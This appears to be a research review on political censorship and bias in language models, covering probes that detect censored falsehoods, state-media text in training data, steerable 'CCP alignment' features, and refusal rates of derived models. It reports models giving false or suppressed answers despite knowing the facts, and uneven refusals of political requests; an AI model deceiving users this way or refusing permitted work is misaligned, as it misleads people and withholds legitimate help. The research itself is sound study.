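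The choice of questions limits the conclusion. From a pool of 960, Casademunt and colleagues selected the questions that the larger model answered least accurately, but favored those it sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. A model may lack the facts needed to answer other questions, and the account of Liu as a Japanese scientist could still be due to ignorance.

The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did almost as well as the uncensored one. Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained errors was less reliable. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones, so its reports were useless as evidence that an answer was false.

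DeepSeek-R1's answers similarly omit information that appears in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms than the answer did.

Probes can also detect the falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about unrelated topics, such as the size of the blue whale, after telling the model to be either accurate or inaccurate. These probes also detected censored answers, though for the larger model, asking it to classify the text worked better.

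*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), an October study from the research organization FAR.AI, used a much larger training set of about 163,000 conversations. In most of the false examples, an assistant contradicted something already established in the conversation. The researchers then applied the probes to answers that six models gave to the same 90 questions about China. For every model except the smallest, all four types of probe had an AUC of at least 98%, meaning that they would score a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98% of the time.

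That result is impressive, but the task was easier than it may appear. A language model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only those it scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100. This excludes many answers that readers would find hardest to judge, such as accurate facts presented in an official framing. A probe might also respond to something that accompanies falsehood, such as an evasive tone, instead of the falsehood itself.

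Even so, the three studies make it unlikely that a difference in values explains the false facts. A model that gave public order more weight than protest could describe the Tiananmen massacre accurately, including the deaths, and still defend the government. The evidence on facts doesn't settle whether a model that stopped giving false answers would keep the official opinion.

### How separable the restriction is

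Much of R1's censorship seems to be separable from its other abilities, but some may survive attempts to remove it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the censorship as neither a "thin detachable mask" nor an "immutable essence". Independent groups have retrained or edited R1 to answer political questions, and it largely kept its reasoning ability and its scores on standard tests. But Casademunt and colleagues report that, in the study on forbidden topics, refusals in line with the party's positions persisted even in versions of models that others had supposedly freed of censorship.

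Work on Qwen3-8B also casts doubt on how deeply the model's policy and knowledge are entangled. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to reconstruct the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama from a list of directions, some shared by both models and some reserved for one of them. The program found these directions, called features, without anyone labelling questions as sensitive or harmless. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party.

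When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the feature, Qwen3-8B answered a question about Tiananmen with propaganda. When they weakened it, the model gave a more truthful answer than usual. It didn't switch to Pearl Harbor, and its text remained coherent across 30 test questions. This suggests that the policy and the facts can be separated in Qwen3-8B, so the wrong events in Frank's study may be due more to his choice of direction than to how Alibaba built the model. However, the two studies graded answers differently, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used a language model to rate alignment and coherence rather than counting correct facts.

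They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending abroad, though not every time they trained the program. The main feature appeared every time, and they found a similar one in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The main feature was specific to China. When they strengthened it during questions about other countries, the model brought up the Chinese Communist Party instead of producing propaganda for those countries. This resembles the spillover CEIAS saw when it asked Kimi about Australia and got an account of the party's leadership. A restriction tied to such a feature could cause spillover whenever a question about another country activated the feature.

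Llama, an American model, has a national slant too. The same method found a feature for American exceptionalism in it, and strengthening that feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't claim to know whether either company deliberately trained its model to have such a feature or whether the features came from the training text.

A trained restriction, unlike a service filter, is present in the downloaded weights. It can also change what an answer says, whereas a filter can only block or replace the text. Many filters look for keywords, but in Qwen3-8B the same keyword produced a stronger or weaker sensitivity signal depending on the rest of the question. A trained restriction also has no single component to switch off, and a clumsy attempt to remove it can damage the model's other answers.

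The censorship is still much narrower than a value. The model refuses mostly on a few subjects, the main feature concerns one country, and the model can still give many of the facts when the restriction weakens. By contrast, a model whose values led it to side with the families in the dispute over the cemetery would have no suppressed answer favouring the clinic. To remove that preference, someone would have to change how the model compares the two sides.

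The evidence on whether censorship can be separated from the rest of a model is incomplete, however. Researchers have mostly checked whether altered models still write coherently, reason and do well on standard tests. A model could pass all of these checks and still answer differently about marriage or taxation. Comparing the original and altered models on such questions would add little work to these experiments.

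### How a broad leaning differs

Training a model on one political subject can also shift its opinions on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in four small Llama and Qwen models, as reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model on one subject at a time, choosing from crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. Rozado did not test RightWingGPT for this effect.

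To find out why, the researchers compared the activity of neurons, the individual units that do calculations within a layer. About 4.35% of the neurons differed strongly between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions whatever the training subject, and about 0.65% were specific to particular subjects. When the researchers copied the activity of the first group from a right-leaning version into the original model, which leaned left, its answers moved to the right on all the subjects. Copying the activity of the subject-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own subject.

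The shared neurons don't fully explain the spread to other subjects. When Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed during training, the spread fell by only 20% on average. The six subjects are also closely linked in American politics, so learning that conservative positions go together may be enough to explain the result. It would be more surprising if training on immigration changed the answer about the clinic and the cemetery.

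Even so, a political leaning that moves answers on crime and the economy together is broader than Chinese censorship that makes a model refuse questions about Tiananmen and answer most others. The same model can contain both, since two of the four models in this experiment were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found political leanings inside Llama. A probe distinguished left from right with up to 90% accuracy, and an intervention on the model's attention heads moved its results on the Political Compass.

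### Grok and Arya

There is no known comparable internal study of Grok or Arya. Researchers need a model's weights to record its hidden states, and those of Grok-1 are too old to explain the later versions. Vlahos and colleagues studied the text of Grokipedia, and Kröger and Barkett looked for changes in Grok's answers, so neither study could examine what happens inside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that when a product's weights are private, outsiders cannot tell where the model's own behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

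xAI could run such a study itself. It could train a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of Grok on immigration alone, identify the neurons that differ, and check whether they also affect its answers on crime and gender. If they did, Grok's conservatism on those subjects would probably have a common source in the weights. If each subject depended on different neurons, separate training on each would be the more likely explanation. For Arya, the first step would be simpler, because comparing its weights with those of the model it was built on would show whether Gab had trained it at all.

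## What shared training data and borrowed models contribute

Companies that sell politically different chatbots often start from the same models or training data as their rivals. Truth Search runs on Perplexity's engine, and Gab may have built Arya on another firm's model. Even a company that trains its own model needs so much text that it ends up using much the same kinds of web pages as everyone else. Products can therefore inherit political leanings or restrictions that their sellers didn't choose.

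### How rival products come to resemble each other

Many companies start with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and filter it in their own ways. The filtering seems to make little political difference. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the published training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models chosen because their datasets don't overlap. It used language models to sort samples of the documents by political leaning and by their position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The four datasets behind the base models leaned the same way on every issue, and their positions had an average correlation of 0.96.

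Companies also train models on answers that other models have written, a practice called distillation, because it is cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model doesn't need many answers to learn what they have in common, including their tone and politics. Naseh and colleagues used only 30 of R1's stock replies about Taiwan to make a Qwen model censor nearly every new question on the subject.

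The quickest way to build a chatbot sold on its politics is to download another company's published weights and train them a little further. The new chatbot keeps whatever the first company trained into the weights unless the further training changes it.

### Chinese state media in Western models

Web text can also carry a government's views into models that the government doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this for China in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, July 2026). They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for copies in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences.

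More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia supplied. The match rate ranged from 3.3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, but was close to the overall rate for documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still train on most of the matching documents.

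OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of their models had memorized the Chinese state's phrasing. They took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the material was in their training data, but a model can complete a phrase without repeating its message in answers to other questions.

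To measure the effect on answers, the researchers continued the training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from relatively little Chinese text. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted but still state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third received a sample of other Chinese web text. Each read up to 64,000 documents. The researchers saved a copy after every 6,400 and gave all the copies the same English post-training so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training:

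win rate = prompts on which the copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government / all prompts

A rate of 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the rate was almost 80% for prompts in Chinese. The other two kinds of text raised it by less, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

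The effect could be much smaller in a commercial model, because the experiment added the articles at the end of Llama 2's training, and recent training data tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as an imitation of how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models.

The researchers therefore looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into a common language, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. When language models were the judges, they did so 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. On questions unrelated to China,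 the research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, no better than chance.

Patriotism among people who write in Chinese could explain why models favour China more in Chinese than in English, regardless of what the state does, but it is harder to explain this way why several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The researchers also tested 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this comparison proves little by itself. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another cause, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. The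 original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers replicated the results on memorization, language and press freedom with the newest models at publication.

### Whether Western models are a neutral baseline

Most tests of Chinese models compare them with American ones. Pan and Xu compared refusals, and Casademunt and colleagues took their list of facts from an OpenAI model. If the American model has also learned from Chinese state media, the comparison will understate how far the Chinese model departs from independent accounts, especially when the questions are in Chinese. The understatement needn't be large. When Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, R1's were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts.

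Western models can also depart from neutrality in the opposite direction. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the assistants their makers had built from them. In each scenario two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and the model has to pick the one that acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which acted less justifiably, and averaged over both orders of the countries' names. If A is China and B its opponent, the score is

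score = log P(A) − log P(B)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

The assistants from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral all scored lower on China than their base models, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Three of the four Chinese companies' models moved in China's favour, while Yi moved slightly against it. Only Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ended up clearly favouring China, rising from −0.15 to +2.91, a final score equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1. With only seven pairs of models, the link between a maker's country and the direction of the change could be chance. Mistral's base model hardly ever gave either permitted answer, so its starting score means little.

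Qwen's result is some of the better evidence that a Chinese model can differ on subjects the rules don't name. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and Qwen favoured China as strongly in routine disputes over airspace or trade as in more political ones. When told to be neutral, it still favoured China, but about half as strongly. When it could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, however, it chose China hardly more often than the other country. Qwen could also favour China without weighing considerations differently.

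Some Western models are also more cautious about criticism of foreign rulers than of their own. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political material about leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for political criticism in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. If Claude Sonnet 4 were the baseline for flyers about Xi, no Chinese model could refuse more often.

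The choice of baseline should therefore depend on the question. For facts, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989, a tester can check a chatbot's answers against documents instead of another chatbot. The best way to find what a company added in training is to compare the chatbot with its own base model, where one is available. For opinions, comparing DeepSeek with GPT-4o shows how far the two differ, but not how far either is from neutral.

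### Why models sold as conservative still lean left

In the Washington Post's test, Arya gave far more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones, and Grok gave slightly more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that xAI probably trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs, but offers no evidence for either. Two papers also suggest that training data may explain why models in general lean left, though neither measured that data. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it examined were economically left-wing and socially libertarian, and suggests that they were trained on similar text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* calls the make-up of the training data "one possible explanation", and notes that English-language news and academic writing tend to be liberal.

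Ceron and colleagues did measure it. The table shows what share of the sampled documents leaned each way.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 base model, later stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
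| The Pile | Pythia base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. On the eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at an average of 0.88.

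That correlation is less convincing than it sounds, because each comparison has only eight points, one for each issue, and the datasets are so alike that a typical left-leaning model would match almost any of them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the data to be the cause, which would require training the same model with and without the imbalance. The Llama 2 experiment is a test of this kind, but it concerned Chinese state news. It shows that political text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't show that ordinary web text gives American models their position on taxes.

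Bladon and Bent argue that post-training matters more than the original training text, since six of their seven base models were close to neutral on China. But Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most issues, though more weakly. The studies covered different topics, and a preference between countries may arise at a different stage from a preference for welfare spending. Bladon and Bent also concede that their base models may have had preferences that a forced choice didn't reveal. In both studies, leanings were usually stronger after post-training.

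A second proposed cause is the preferences of the people who rate answers, but the evidence on this is thinner. The imbalance in OLMo's post-training data is in the texts, so it doesn't show the politics of any rater. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained only to prefer true statements drifted left, which suggests that a political lean can appear even when nobody scores answers for their politics. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would have conservatives and liberals rate the same answers, train one model on each set of ratings, and compare the results.

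The idea that Grok and Arya copied their politics from other chatbots is also conjecture. The Taiwan experiment shows that training on another chatbot's answers can transfer a political position, but it does not show that xAI or Gab did this.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming in its title that the lean is inevitable in models trained to follow human values. I think this is too strong, because Rozado moved an OpenAI model to the right for less than $300. The lean is more likely a default. Web text and common post-training data both favour it, and a company that corrects its model only on gender or immigration, or only through a system prompt, leaves it in place elsewhere. This would fit both Grok's mixture of positions and Arya's results through the API, but nobody can check unless xAI and Gab publish their training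 data.

### What a borrowed model brings with it

Chinese companies let others build on many of their models, and the resulting models sometimes keep the original restrictions. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found 19 models that six Japanese companies had built on Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models by July 2025. Qwen is popular for this because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. Some of the 19 were registered as "domestic base models" in projects backed by Japan's economy ministry.

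The researchers tested four of the Japanese models, all based on Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked 300 questions in Chinese, taken from a practice set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help companies prepare for the approval test. A program counted answers that contained a refusal or a phrase such as "as an AI language model".

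| Models | Average share of refusals and reservations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| 4 Japanese models built on Qwen | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

Two of the Japanese models declined none of the questions, one declined 11% and one declined 35.7%. These rates don't prove that the refusals have a Chinese origin, because many of the questions are requests for help with something dubious, such as spreading false information in support of Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B declined more often than the Japanese model that declined 11%.

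The wording of the answers is better evidence. One Japanese model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. Another called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. A Japanese company is very unlikely to have trained its model to give these answers, so they almost certainly came from Qwen.

Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why two models declined so often and two never did, since the published descriptions of all four mention further training on Japanese text. Some developers may have started from Qwen's base model and others from the finished assistant. If Alibaba adds most of the restriction in post-training, a developer who starts from the base model avoids much of it. The researchers withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't check this. A refusal rate of 0% doesn't rule out narrative steering. All the questions were in Chinese,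 so the test doesn't show how the models would answer a Japanese customer in Japanese.

A restriction can also weaken when one model is trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, and Casademunt and colleagues found that it gave false answers about sensitive Chinese subjects significantly less often than R1. They suggest this may be because the original Llama was uncensored, but they didn't test this and left the model out of their study. The reason may equally be that the training examples contained few of R1's political answers.

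Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained R1 to answer the questions it censors, and released the results as R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1. R1 censored mainly by giving stock statements rather than refusing, so a lower refusal rate would be weak evidence that the retraining worked. A better test would be to ask the original and retrained models the same questions in Chinese and count the relevant facts in each answer.
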